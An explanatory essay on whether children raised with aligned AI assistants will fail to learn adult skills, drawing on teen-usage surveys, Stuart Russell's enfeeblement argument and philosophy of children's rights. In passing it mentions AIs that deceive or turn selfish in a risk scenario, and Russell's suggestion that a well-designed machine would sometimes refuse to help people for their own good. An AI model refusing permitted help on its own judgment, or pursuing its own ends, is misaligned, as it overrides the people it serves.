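# Children raised with aligned AI and the passing of skills between generations

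## How children acquire adult skills, and what AI could change

Children learn most adult skills from other people, through teaching, imitation and practice. Reading, arithmetic, carpentry and law all pass from one generation to the next this way, which anthropologists call cultural transmission to distinguish it from genetic inheritance. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can write, calculate and reason lets adults hand over tasks that used to require those skills. Their children may then never do these tasks, and so never learn the skills. People disagree about whether this will happen and how bad it would be. There is no direct evidence yet, because nobody has grown from infancy to adulthood with a capable AI at hand. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology to a mass public, in November 2022.

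Suppose a mother writes well, can work out what a loan will cost her, and can usually spot a bad argument. When her daughter is two, the mother gets an AI assistant and gradually hands all of this over to it. The girl grows up in a house where nobody drafts a letter or does arithmetic. By fifteen, she gets good letters from the same assistant but has never written one herself.

By then neither the mother nor her daughter can write a decent letter alone. The mother has lost a skill she once had, which is called deskilling. The daughter never acquired the skill because a machine did the tasks that would have taught her, which is called never-skilling. Writers on AI risk use a wider term, enfeeblement, for a gradual loss of human abilities as machines take over the tasks that used them, and it covers both cases. Because the letters they produce with AI are as good as ever, detecting either problem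 requires looking at unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI.

Only the mother can compare life with the skill and life without it. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, was in her position when he began using ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers. After some months he noticed that he "cannot write anymore", as FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* recounts. He stopped using it for writing and went on using it for code. He could choose like that, one skill at a time, because he remembered what writing had been like. The daughter can hear about writing from her mother, or watch a classmate do it, but she has no earlier self to set beside her present one and nothing to miss. (The mother is not a neutral judge either. She spent years learning to write, and she may prize the skill partly for that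 reason.)

### What a skill needs in order to pass on

To learn to write well, a child needs skilled writers to learn from, practice, a reason to make the effort, and some way to tell good writers from bad ones. AI could weaken or strengthen each of these.

Skilled people matter because much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down and learners pick it up by working beside someone who has it. Examples are knowing when to stop revising and sensing that a total looks wrong. A mother who stops writing keeps some of this knowledge for years, but her daughter no longer sees her use it. But many children never had a good writer at home, and an AI that can go through a draft line by line gives them a teacher they would otherwise lack. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked Americans aged 13 to 17 to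 compare today's AI with people who do various jobs for a living. On teaching a skill, 34% expected AI to do better and 26% expected it to do worse. It was the only one of the six jobs where more teenagers favoured the AI. These are opinions, so they don't show whether an AI can pass on tacit knowledge.

The most immediate threat from AI seems to be to practice. Teachers set essays so that pupils will make the effort of writing them, and homework outsourcing, which means having an AI complete the assignment, removes that effort. How much practice pupils get depends largely on the kind of AI they use. An answer-giving AI is a general assistant that supplies solutions on request, while a guided tutor is designed to offer hints and questions and hold back full solutions. But a determined pupil can practise with either. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who appears in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out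 of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), has general chatbots write sample test questions, which he then answers himself.

Children usually put up with years of doing something badly because the skill will be useful later or because adults insist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first motive could fail through "anticipatory disinvestment": once a task looks like a candidate for automation, people and firms have less reason to develop the human ability to do it. A fourteen-year-old who believes that machines will do all the translating by the time she is twenty-five may drop French today, whether or not she is right. If enough others do the same, the resulting shortage of translators makes the machines more necessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases a larger argument on the same loss of incentive. But while AI reduces the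 reward for learning a skill, it also makes learning easier. A child stuck on a problem at nine in the evening, with nobody to ask, often gives up, and a hint from an AI might keep her going.

Learners also have to know whom to copy and whether their own work is improving. If an assistant writes everybody's letters, a good letter is no longer a sign of a good writer. Something similar may already be happening with mathematics homework, where FutureEd reports that Rismanchian and his co-workers saw scores rise in unsupervised practice and fall under supervision. AI can also help learners judge their work by giving them frank comments within seconds. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old whom KJZZ also quotes, has Grammarly or ChatGPT grade her finished essays and then edits them. This works best for learners who can already tell which comments are sound.

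If any of these conditions fails, it can make the others more likely to fail a generation later. Children who do not practise writing become parents who can neither show others how to write nor judge whether their own children write well.

### What it means for the AI to be aligned

Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what the people it serves want. Kulveit and colleagues use the term in roughly this way, to describe how well a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. "What they want" could mean what they ask for now or what they would want with better information and time to think, and the difference matters a great deal here.

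The two senses of alignment can lead an AI to respond differently to the same request. Suppose the daughter, now eleven, asks on a school night for the answers to ten fractions problems so that she can go to bed. An AI aligned in the first sense gives her the answers. An AI aligned in the second sense has to consider what she would want if she understood the purpose of the exercise, and perhaps what she will wish at thirty that she had done at eleven, so it might give her a hint and suggest doing three of the problems. The second AI does not obviously serve her better, because somebody has to estimate her reflective wishes, and at eleven she has hardly begun to form them. The mother's wishes also complicate the choice, since she may want her daughter to learn fractions or may just want her asleep.

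The subject assumes, for the sake of argument, that alignment has succeeded in one sense or the other. This does not describe the chatbots of 2026, but it separates the loss of skills from other harms an AI could cause. If an AI deceived people or pursued ends of its own, lost skills would be one harm among several, and the remedy would be to fix the AI or stop using it. In the mother's house, the assistant is honest, does what she wants and writes better than she ever did, yet her daughter still cannot write. The assumption also removes a familiar argument for keeping skills alive, that people must be able to check a machine they have no reason to trust. The argument from interruption still applies, because even a perfectly faithful assistant can lose power.

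Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that the influence this gives people could weaken even if every AI system did what its designers intended. They write about political and economic influence and do not study children, but a population that never acquired adult skills would have less labour and thought to offer or withhold.

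### How many children use AI for schoolwork, and for what

Most American teenagers now use AI for schoolwork, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Four surveys are recent and large enough to compare. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns on children's use of technology, published *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which it calls a census, and *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which deals only with schoolwork. The research organisation RAND ran the third, which EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead* describes in some detail. The fourth, by Pew, is the oldest.

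| Survey | Dates | Sample | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, teen survey | April–May 2026 | 1,017 aged 13–17 | Any AI tool for schoolwork, in class or at home | 70% |
| RAND, in EdexLive's account | May 2026 | about 1,800 aged 12–18 | AI for homework | 49% |
| Common Sense Media, census | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | AI, including search-engine summaries, for schoolwork or homework | 85% of AI users, or about 73% of all |
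| McClain and colleagues, for Pew | September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot to "get help with schoolwork" | 54% |

The first two rows come from the same month but differ by 21 points. Wording probably explains much of the difference. For *Teens in the AI Era*, Common Sense Media asked "which of the following do you use AI for?" and listed kinds of tools, including writing assistants such as Grammarly. Its questionnaire covered classwork, while RAND's figure is for homework.

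Trends are hard to judge for similar reasons. RAND's own figure rose from 40% in May 2025 to 49% in May 2026, but the researchers did not test the change for statistical significance. In December 2025, RAND recorded 46% of middle schoolers and 63% of high schoolers, according to K-12 Dive, which does not fit a steady rise.

Many children start using AI well before their teens. In the Common Sense Media census, 81% of children aged 9 to 12 had used AI in some form. Of those, 74% had used it for schoolwork, or about six in ten of all children that age. Daily use for schoolwork is less common but rises with age. It was 12% among AI users aged 9 to 12 and 30% among those aged 16 and 17.

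How teenagers use AI for schoolwork matters for how much they practise. Common Sense Media found that 63% of those who use it for schoolwork get answers from it. Of all these users, 35% fix or improve the answer with what they know, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 25% use it as it is; some do more than one. The 25% are roughly one in six American teenagers. More of the users, 77%, also get help that stops short of an answer, such as ideas for how to begin (45%), a check on finished work (43%) or comments on their own draft (40%). General assistants, which give answers, are far more widely used than AI tutors (68% against 14%). *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 by the nonprofit Britebound. Finding answers to homework problems was the most common use, at 61%, and 24% had AI draft papers.

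These figures do not show how often a given teenager does any of it, so someone who copied one answer counts the same as someone who copies every night. Pew also asked how much of their schoolwork teenagers do "with the help of" chatbots. McClain and colleagues report that 10% said all or most of it, 21% some, 23% a little, and 45% did not use chatbots for schoolwork. So only a minority relied heavily on chatbots a year ago, and even those who answered "all or most" may include pupils who work out every answer themselves and then use a chatbot to check it.

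The survey question that comes closest to measuring how children perform without AI is in the Common Sense Media census. Of the children who use AI for homework, 16% said they have difficulty starting or finishing it when they cannot use AI, rising to 28% among daily users. This difficulty should not be attributed to AI use alone, because some of the daily users were probably struggling already. Children who find mathematics hard to learn are more likely than those who do not to use AI for schoolwork at least weekly (55% against 46%).

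RAND's *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026) matched 533 teenagers with their own parents. Among teenagers whose parents used AI frequently, 63% used it for homework, compared with 40% of those whose parents never used it. The matched group was small and not representative, but the pattern is what one would expect if the habit of asking AI passed from parents to children through ordinary cultural transmission. Education Week's *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?* (2026) reports that even among parents who believe AI undermines critical thinking, 53% encourage their children to use it, though most parents who encourage it advise some restraint.

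In Common Sense Media's teen survey, 39% of users also felt they were missing out on learning when AI helped them complete assignments, while 66% said it helped them understand the work. These teenagers can still compare learning with AI to learning without it. A teenager aged 13 to 17 in May 2026 was between nine and fourteen when ChatGPT appeared, and had learned to read, write and add without it. The daughter in the example will not have that earlier experience, and the oldest children like her are only now starting school.

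### Whether children will fail to learn, and whether that would wrong them

Surveys like these, and especially experiments, can help show whether children will fail to acquire skills that their parents had. Whether that failure would wrong the children is a moral question that such evidence cannot settle by itself. Someone could expect the daughter never to write unaided and still think she has lost nothing that anyone owed her, much as few adults feel wronged because nobody taught them to use a slide rule. Someone could also think that her mother wronged her even though she is content, perhaps by appeal to what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future, the idea that adults must keep a child's future choices available until the child can make them. Her contentment does little to settle the question, because she has never had the skill and cannot say what she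 is missing. Some facts do matter to the moral question, above all how much of the skill she could still acquire at thirty if she wanted it then.

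## The case that learning stops when it no longer pays

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that people learn hard things mostly because they have to, and that good enough AI would end the need, even if it were fully aligned. He makes the argument in the closing pages of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping AI under human control, and most fully in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. A shorter version appears in his essay *If We Succeed* (2022).

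### Why people have borne the cost of learning

Russell estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived and that together they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. He gives no derivation, but his point is that the effort is enormous and that every generation has had to repeat it. That would still hold if the figure were several times larger or smaller. Books don't remove the need for this effort, because a manual on bridges is useless until somebody has understood it. People could therefore keep a civilisation going only by teaching its knowledge to each new generation.

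In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell explains why people have gone to the trouble of learning: "it's all because you have to", since otherwise civilisation falls apart. Pupils revising for an exam are usually thinking about the grade, but Russell sees grades, accolades and Nobel prizes as ways in which a society that needs competent people gives individuals a reason to study. He thinks people esteem learning mainly because it has been useful, and that the rival explanation, which credits the Enlightenment, is mostly wrong.

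Machines change this because they can hold the knowledge and act on it without a human reader. Nobody then needs a new generation of engineers to keep the power on, and the customs that reward learning lose their purpose. Russell thinks that these customs might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it", and that the process would be very hard to reverse.

People might see this coming and still not stop it, because it is a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's sensible decision adds to a result that nobody wants. A girl deciding whether to spend years on mathematics that a machine already does better would have to do all the work herself. The benefit Russell cares about, a human race able to run its own affairs, is spread over everybody and hardly depends on what she does, so she reasonably skips the mathematics, and everyone else does the same.

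*Human Compatible* therefore proposes a cultural remedy, a movement to make people value "autonomy, agency, and ability", which Russell likens to the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help us for our own good, but in *If We Succeed* he adds that exertion is tiring and people may choose to build machines that are "just a little more helpful". He doesn't claim to have a solution, and he tells the interviewer that he is no professional in this area. He makes one large exception for work such as childcare and care of the elderly, where people would probably keep an advantage because it helps to know from experience what another person feels. He thinks this work is badly paid today because nobody has done the research that would make people really good at it. Learning to do it well might still pay long after learning accounting no longer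 does.

### How the argument runs through children

No adult has to forget anything for this to happen. Suppose that children normally start algebra at twelve, that from 2030 no child starts it, and that everyone who already knows algebra remembers it perfectly for life. In 2060 nobody under forty can solve an equation, and early in the next century the last person who can will die. Not one person has lost a skill along the way. (Populations may also lose skills that they still need, which is one reading of the archaeology of Tasmania.)

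Skills stop being passed on only if children lose the motive to learn and adults lose the motive to teach. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes about the adults' motive, the practical incentive to pass civilisation on to the next generation. Adults can lose that incentive while they are still fully competent. A mother who has an AI assistant write her letters could still teach her daughter to write, but she lacks a reason to insist on it.

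Introducing the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asks how children who never expect to need a job would become informed enough to work out what they want AIs to do. The question is especially awkward for aligned AI, which takes its direction from what people want. Russell adds to the difficulty in *If We Succeed*, where he writes that infants lack the rich preferences of adults and probably acquire some of them by absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of the people around them. He is discussing human preferences in general, but the point applies to the daughter, who has never seen an adult struggle over a paragraph and could reasonably conclude that nobody cares about being able to write one.

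Whenever Russell describes where this might end, he cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine feeds, houses and entertains them. They depend on it more and more and understand it less and less, until ritual has replaced engineering and nobody can repair the Machine when it fails. Kuno, the main character, sees what is happening but can't prevent it. In a detail Russell does not use, a parent's duties end at the child's birth under the Machine's rule book, and public nurseries take over.

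In the interview, Russell points out that the people in Forster's story, with nothing useful to do, spend their time on lectures given from a distance. This makes the story slightly odd support for his view, because the characters are still curious in a way. They collect ideas about everything but can make nothing, perhaps because hearing about bridges is more pleasant than the tedious work of calculating loads. If so, people might lose the skills even if they stay curious. The story's horror also comes from the breakdown, whereas Russell would consider the loss of purpose and knowledge a disaster even if the machines ran perfectly for ever. Readers who disagree with him on this will be frightened by the breakdown instead. Because the story is fiction, it makes his fear vivid but does not make it more probable.

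### Enfeeblement in later writing on AI risk

Later writers on AI risk took up the idea of enfeeblement, but most of them describe people losing abilities they already have. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of assistance or interference from AI. They worry particularly that weakened people and institutions would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Their discussion of enfeeblement doesn't mention children who fail to learn, but it proposes tracking literacy, numeracy, attention span and similar abilities to detect any decline. The results would depend heavily on who was tested. In the algebra example, a test of all adults in 2040 would show a drop of less than a tenth, while a test of twenty-year-olds would show that the skill had disappeared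 among them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) contains the story closest to Russell's mechanism. People first let AI draft their emails, competition then pushes companies to automate whole departments, and eventually people "have few incentives to gain any skills or knowledge" and lose the capacity to govern themselves. The passage is about humans in general, but an incentive to gain skills matters most to people who have not gained them yet. The AIs in this story also turn out to be selfish, so it mixes the effects of lost incentives and failed alignment.

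The idea was familiar by 2024, when *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of published AI risks, listed people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how this might happen to present users. Each decision to delegate is reasonable, but together these decisions reduce people's skill and confidence, which makes the next delegation more reasonable still. People may also stop being able to tell when the AI's advice is bad. Their account describes deskilling and does not separately consider never-skilling.

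*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) comes closer to the case of the daughter. It imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and argues that people may still lose critical thinking, decision-making and even social care. It rejects the assumption that such skills are innate and fixed. If that is right, every child has to learn them afresh, although the paper's thesis is about losing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) does consider people who are still learning. It suggests that systems which divide work between people and AIs should sometimes deliberately give a person a task, even if that is less efficient, and should withdraw help from junior staff as they improve. But junior staff are adults with a job, so they still have the practical reason to learn that Russell expects to disappear.

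The evidence is thin even for the weaker claim that heavy users today are losing abilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of chatbot risks, accepts that repeated delegation can displace practice, but cautions that a study of critical thinking at a single point in time cannot show that AI caused a decline.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk, and that the deeper loss would be the capacity to care about anything enough to take trouble over it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can.) He treats caring as a set of skills that people must practise to keep, such as putting a vague unease into words or committing oneself without a guarantee of success. An assistant that drafts someone's arguments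 removes a chance to practise. Rousse discusses raising a child only as a model of good care, but if he is right, never-skilling could go deeper than Russell suggests, since a child might grow up without algebra and also without the disposition to seek it out. This remains a conjecture, because Rousse offers a philosophical analysis and no data.

### Whether effort depends on usefulness

Russell's argument depends on the claim that people would make much less effort to learn if learning were not useful. Nobody can test this directly yet, because today's pupils still sit exams and expect to need jobs, however much they use chatbots.

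In the interview, Wiblin objected that many people learn things out of curiosity that are no use in their work, and that AI might make education far more entertaining. Russell replied that curiosity depends on circumstances. He pointed to children "raised by wolves", who, if they survive, do not speak, write poetry or try to learn physics. He concluded that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture and is not innate.

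The comparison doesn't give his argument enough support. A child alone in the woods has no practical reason to study physics, but she also has no language, no company and nobody to look after her, so we can't tell from her case which of these curiosity requires. A child growing up with an AI would lack only the practical reason. Most reports of children living alone in the wild are also old and poorly documented.

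When Wiblin suggested that people would do whatever they found most fulfilling, Russell answered that culture determines what that is. He mentioned the Incas, who he had heard used to drag thorned ropes across their tongues, though the practice is better attested among the Maya. The example weakens his case, because a culture that can get people to do that can presumably get them to do algebra with no practical use. Russell might well agree, since he is asking for a cultural movement. But then his argument supports only the weaker conclusion that learning would have to survive on esteem, habit and enjoyment alone, and he thinks these motives would not last long without a deliberate effort to maintain them.

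Chess and Go give some reason to think people will keep learning skills that machines have mastered. The program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the leading Go player, Ke Jie, in 2017, as Russell recounts. People went on learning both games, often by studying with programs that beat them. Chess.com, the largest chess site, opened ten years after Kasparov's defeat. By its own count it passed 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These are registered accounts, many of them surely dormant or duplicates, and the pandemic and a popular television drama contributed a lot to the growth. Still, unbeatable machines evidently did not put people off chess. The evidence from Go is less clear. In Japan the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot have started the decline.

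Chess is a poor guide to algebra because hardly anyone learned chess to earn a living, so Deep Blue took away almost nobody's reason for playing. Beginners can also enjoy chess on the first afternoon, while algebra can take years to become interesting. Unlike pupils factorising quadratics, chess players have opponents of their own strength, and the best players have an audience that wants to watch people compete rather than machines.

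School exams rank pupils against each other, and coming top brings admiration even if a machine could have scored higher. If pupils sat their exams without AI, they might keep competing, much as chess players have. But Russell doubts that they would still care about their rank once it no longer led to a job.

Even if every Chess.com account belonged to a different person, the members would make up about one in forty of the world's population, whereas schools try to teach algebra to nearly everyone. If algebra became a hobby like chess, it would have keen amateurs and a few masters. That might well be enough to preserve the knowledge, which would answer Russell's fear that a trillion years of learning would be lost, but most children would still grow up without learning algebra.

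Latin is a better comparison, because it was once useful and then stopped being so. Scholars across Europe worked in Latin until roughly the eighteenth century. British schools kept teaching it long afterwards, partly because Oxford and Cambridge required it of applicants until about 1960, and the number of pupils taking it fell steeply once the requirement ended. The parallel is loose, since Latin had a social prestige that algebra lacks. But Latin declined slowly while an institution gave pupils an artificial reason to learn it, and once that reason was gone, only a small minority kept studying it out of curiosity.

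## The case that adults cannot accept dependence for their children

Few people think British schools wronged anyone when they stopped teaching Latin to most pupils. Letting a child grow up unable to write because a machine does all the writing seems more serious, yet adults are surely free to give up writing themselves. Anyone who accepts the adult's choice but objects to raising a child this way has to explain the difference.

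### What adults may give up for themselves

The mother in the earlier example has good reasons to let an assistant write her letters. The letters are better and her evenings are free. After years of writing, she knows what she is giving up, and if she misses it she can start again, at least while she remembers how. An outsider who tried to stop her for her own good would be relying on his guess about her interests, which is probably worse than hers.

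John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of leaving such choices to the person they affect, but Mill does not extend this freedom to selling oneself into slavery. He argues that we respect people's voluntary choices out of regard for their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), keeps Mill's conclusion but corrects the reasoning. The man chooses freely, and he may even be right that slavery would serve his interests. Dworkin thinks others may still stop him to protect the choices he could make later. He draws from this the narrow principle that people may restrict an adult's liberty for his own good if doing so preserves a wider range of freedom for him.

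Depending on an aligned AI for one's letters is very different from slavery, because a slave serves a master's purposes, while the AI serves the mother's and she can stop using it at any time. Addiction is a closer comparison. Dworkin suggests that rational people would agree in advance to some protection against far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions, such as taking addictive drugs. But he concedes that even heroin might not seriously disrupt someone's plans if a cheap and adequate supply were always available. A reliable assistant provides such a supply of letters. So neither Mill nor Dworkin gives anyone much reason to interfere with the mother, as long as she can still change her mind.

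Mill thinks citizens should often run their own affairs even where officials would run them better, because serving on a jury or managing a charity trains their judgement. Writing could do the same for someone whose assistant writes better than she does, and that may be a reason for her to keep writing. But Mill treats this as a question of people's development, not their liberty, so it does not entitle anyone to make her.

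He is much stricter about children. His principle of liberty covers only adults, and he complains that parents claim as a liberty what is in fact power over another person. In *On Liberty* he argues that anyone who brings a child into the world owes that child an education, and that the state should enforce the duty "up to a certain standard". Parents could choose how to provide it. The state would examine every child, beginning with whether the child could read by a fixed age, and could fine the father of one who couldn't. Yearly examinations on a growing range of subjects would then check that children had kept what they learned. If pupils sat these examinations without AI, the results would measure unassisted performance, and the daughter would fail any paper that asked her to write a letter.

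### Rights that adults hold in trust

Mill asserts the duty to educate more than he argues for it. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", Joel Feinberg tried to derive something similar from rights that nearly everyone grants to adults, such as the right to choose their own religion, work and spouse. An infant cannot exercise these rights yet, but somebody can already make it impossible for her to exercise them later. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cut off the legs of a two-month-old who cannot yet walk would violate, in advance, her right to walk down a public pavement. He calls such rights "rights-in-trust", and together they make up the right to an open future.

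*Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later paper on Feinberg's view, describes the trustee as protecting the child's rights partly against her parents and partly against the child herself. A trustee may give away her own money but not money she holds for someone else, however sure she is that the other person will never want it. Similarly, the mother has consented to give up her own writing, but if her daughter has a right to decide at thirty whether to depend on a machine, the mother cannot decide for her by leaving her no alternative.

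In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Millum argues that the derivation fails because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A small child has no autonomy yet to respect, and the autonomy she will have at thirty cannot by itself make anything wrong now. Millum thinks the amputation example misleads people because amputation also violates the infant's existing right to bodily integrity.

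This may be too hasty. Someone who hides a bomb in a school on a thirty-year timer wrongs the children it will injure, even though none of them has been born. Similarly, an act today could wrong the adult whom it will deprive of a choice. But this only partly supports the daughter's complaint. The bomber does something to his victims, whereas the mother only fails to teach her daughter to write, and adults have no general right to be taught skills. Millum similarly argues that every competent adult has a right to own property, but that it doesn't follow that anyone must give her some. The daughter's complaint therefore depends on a duty to teach, and Mill's is the obvious candidate because it falls on parents in particular.

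Until recently, a person who could not write also missed most of the opportunities that writing brings. With an AI assistant, the daughter may have more of these opportunities than her mother ever did. She can use it to petition the council, apply for jobs in four languages and publish a novel. The only option she lacks is doing these things herself. Someone who defends her open future has to show that this option deserves protection even when losing it leaves her with nearly all her others. That is easy enough if the assistant might fail or its owner might withdraw it, but it becomes harder the more dependable the assistant is.

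### The Amish case

The best-known legal case on how much schooling parents may withhold is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy belonged to Amish churches, whose members farm, live apart from modern society and reject cars, telephones and television. They took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and a county court fined them $5 each. The Amish accepted the first eight grades because their children needed to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. They believed that high school would draw the children towards worldly values at the age when they should be learning farm and household work by doing it.

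Wisconsin argued that schooling prepares people to take part in politics and support themselves, and that children who later left the Amish would be ill-equipped without it. The Court sided with the parents, concluding that one or two more years of school would add little to the community's own training, which had kept its members self-supporting and law-abiding for more than two hundred years in America. The Court called the worry about children who leave "highly speculative".

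This ruling would give little support to parents who raise a child to depend on AI. The Court protected the Amish way of life because it was religious, and said that a philosophical choice like Henry Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond would not qualify. It also stressed that the Amish did not claim to have recently discovered a more enlightened way of rearing children for modern life, which is roughly what an enthusiast for AI would claim. More importantly, Amish children who missed some high school learned to run a farm instead, and a study the defence presented at trial found that Amish eighth-graders did about as well as others in basic skills. The daughter might learn something else in the hours she does not spend writing, but nothing ensures that she will. Amish training also made children less dependent on the outside world, while her upbringing would make her more dependent on it.

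Justice Byron White's concurring opinion, which two colleagues joined, comes closest to the problem of never-skilling. He found the case close. He would have judged it very differently if the Amish had kept their children out of school altogether, but he could accept the exemption because eight grades gave them "the basic tools of literacy". He noted that some of these children might want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers or historians, but Wisconsin had not convinced him that leaving school so early would make them "unable to acquire new academic skills later". His reasoning suggests a rule he does not quite state, that parents may leave gaps in a child's education if the child can fill them as an adult.

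Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Supreme Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one. The majority had seen no specific evidence that the Amish lose members, but Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30% of its members, and other reports of losses of up to half. He thought children of fourteen or fifteen were mature enough to say what they wanted, and that courts should ask them. Frieda Yoder, aged fifteen, was the only child who had testified, and she said that religion was her only reason for leaving school. Douglas therefore agreed with the majority about her father but dissented about the other two men, whose children had not testified. The majority replied that the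 children were not parties to the case and that Wisconsin had never claimed they wanted to stay at school.

Consulting the daughter would come too late. Her mother got the assistant when the girl was two, so by the time a judge would listen to her, she would have missed most of the practice. Douglas also doesn't discuss a difficulty with Frieda's answer, which is that she had spent fifteen years in the community whose rules she endorsed.

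### A wager on the child's later agreement

Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that parents may, and sometimes must, restrict children who are too young to consult, because children lack some of the capacities they need for rational decisions. They find it hard to put off a pleasure, for example. But he compares each restriction to a bet that the child will eventually see that her parent was right. The bet relies on what Dworkin calls "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome. A mother who makes an eight-year-old practise spelling is betting that the child will be glad of it at twenty.

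Dworkin writes about restrictions, but leaving a child untaught is also a choice that the adult may later welcome or resent, so a mother who restricts nothing and lets the assistant do everything is making a bet too. The possible losses are unequal. A daughter who resents having been taught to write has lost some hours of her childhood and can stop writing whenever she likes, while one who resents not having been taught has to start from nothing as an adult. That is a reason to teach writing even if the mother thinks her daughter will probably never care about it. It isn't a reason to teach everything, because each skill takes time from something else, and it is a weaker reason for any skill that an adult can pick up easily.

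The mother can also improve her odds by insisting on skills that are useful in almost any life, since she then doesn't have to guess which life her daughter will choose. Dworkin thinks people want some goods, such as health, whatever else they want, and he notes that defenders of compulsory education use this argument.

The mother may be right even if her daughter never comes to agree with her. C. L. Ten's discussion of Mill, in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, considers a man who condemns passers-by for pulling him back from an unsafe bridge. Ten argues that the man's complaint does not make the rescue wrong. If so, something other than his agreement must have made it right, and in the daughter's case that would have to be her interests.

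### Whether any upbringing keeps a future open

In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), Claudia Mills's main objection to Feinberg is that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child cannot spend the same hour practising the piano and playing football, and a child who grows up in one faith cannot also grow up in another. Feinberg invites the objection by writing that children should reach maturity with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible".

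Millum gives two examples of parents who would have violated their children's right to as many options as possible, if children had such a right. In the first, a local sect admits only people it baptised as infants, and Graeme closes that option to his baby daughter for good when he declines its leader's offer to baptise her at home for free. In the second, Shamina takes a better job in a city where her son's new school teaches one fewer language and offers no music lessons. Hardly anyone believes that either parent violated a child's right. A positive version of the right, which would require parents or the state to supply the means for every option, would ruin whoever had to pay.

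Defenders usually reply that the right covers a threshold of basic competences and a reasonable range of options, not the largest possible range. Mill's standard and Justice White's tools of literacy are both thresholds of this kind. Millum finds the reply plausible but points out that accepting it gives up what made Feinberg's argument attractive, which was that it seemed to derive what children are owed from the rights of adults. Those rights don't determine where the threshold lies. Other moral considerations have to set it, and the right to an open future then adds nothing to them. In *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum goes further and argues that there is no distinctive right of this kind. Where claims made in its name are justified, he thinks, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights can support them.

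This is less of a defeat for the daughter than it sounds, because her interests already have legal standing in most places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, most countries, though not the United States, have ratified the United Nations convention that makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. But someone who thinks her mother should teach her to write now has to show that writing will be good for her in a world full of capable assistants, and can't just point out that an option has closed.

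The threshold also changes over time. Eight grades satisfied Wisconsin's law until 1933, and the state raised the requirement as society changed. The threshold could fall for the same reason. White's test was what a person needs "to survive in modern society", and if an assistant can read any document aloud and explain it, survival may require less reading than it did in 1972.

Parents have liberties too, as Shamina's case shows. Once her son has an adequate school, she may weigh her own career against his music. Peter Vallentyne would allow parents less. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), he argues that people who hold the right to raise a child must ensure that their holding it is in the child's best interest, and that they have significantly fewer rights over the child than most people suppose. The dispute matters little for basic skills, because teaching them restricts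 the mother's freedom so little. She can still use the assistant for her own letters, and could even use it to teach her daughter. If the state intervened, Dworkin's principle that it should choose the least restrictive alternative would favour something like Mill's examinations over a ban on AI at home.

A harder objection to answer is that children have always grown up without some of their grandparents' skills, such as using a slide rule or darning a sock, and nobody thinks their parents wronged them (some writers would say the children lost nothing). Defenders of a threshold can answer that darning had few uses, whereas writing is useful in almost everything. That is true today, but to show that it will stay true, they need a way to tell a basic competence from a skill that only looks basic to the people who grew up with it.

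### The adult who would do the judging

The skills an adult would choose to have been taught depend on how she was raised. This is a problem for the suggestion that parents owe children the skills the children would have chosen for themselves, because a two-year-old can't choose a curriculum and the choice has to be the one she would make as an adult. A daughter who learned to write will probably be glad she did, while one who never learned may think of writing much as most people think of calligraphy, as a pleasant hobby for those with the time.

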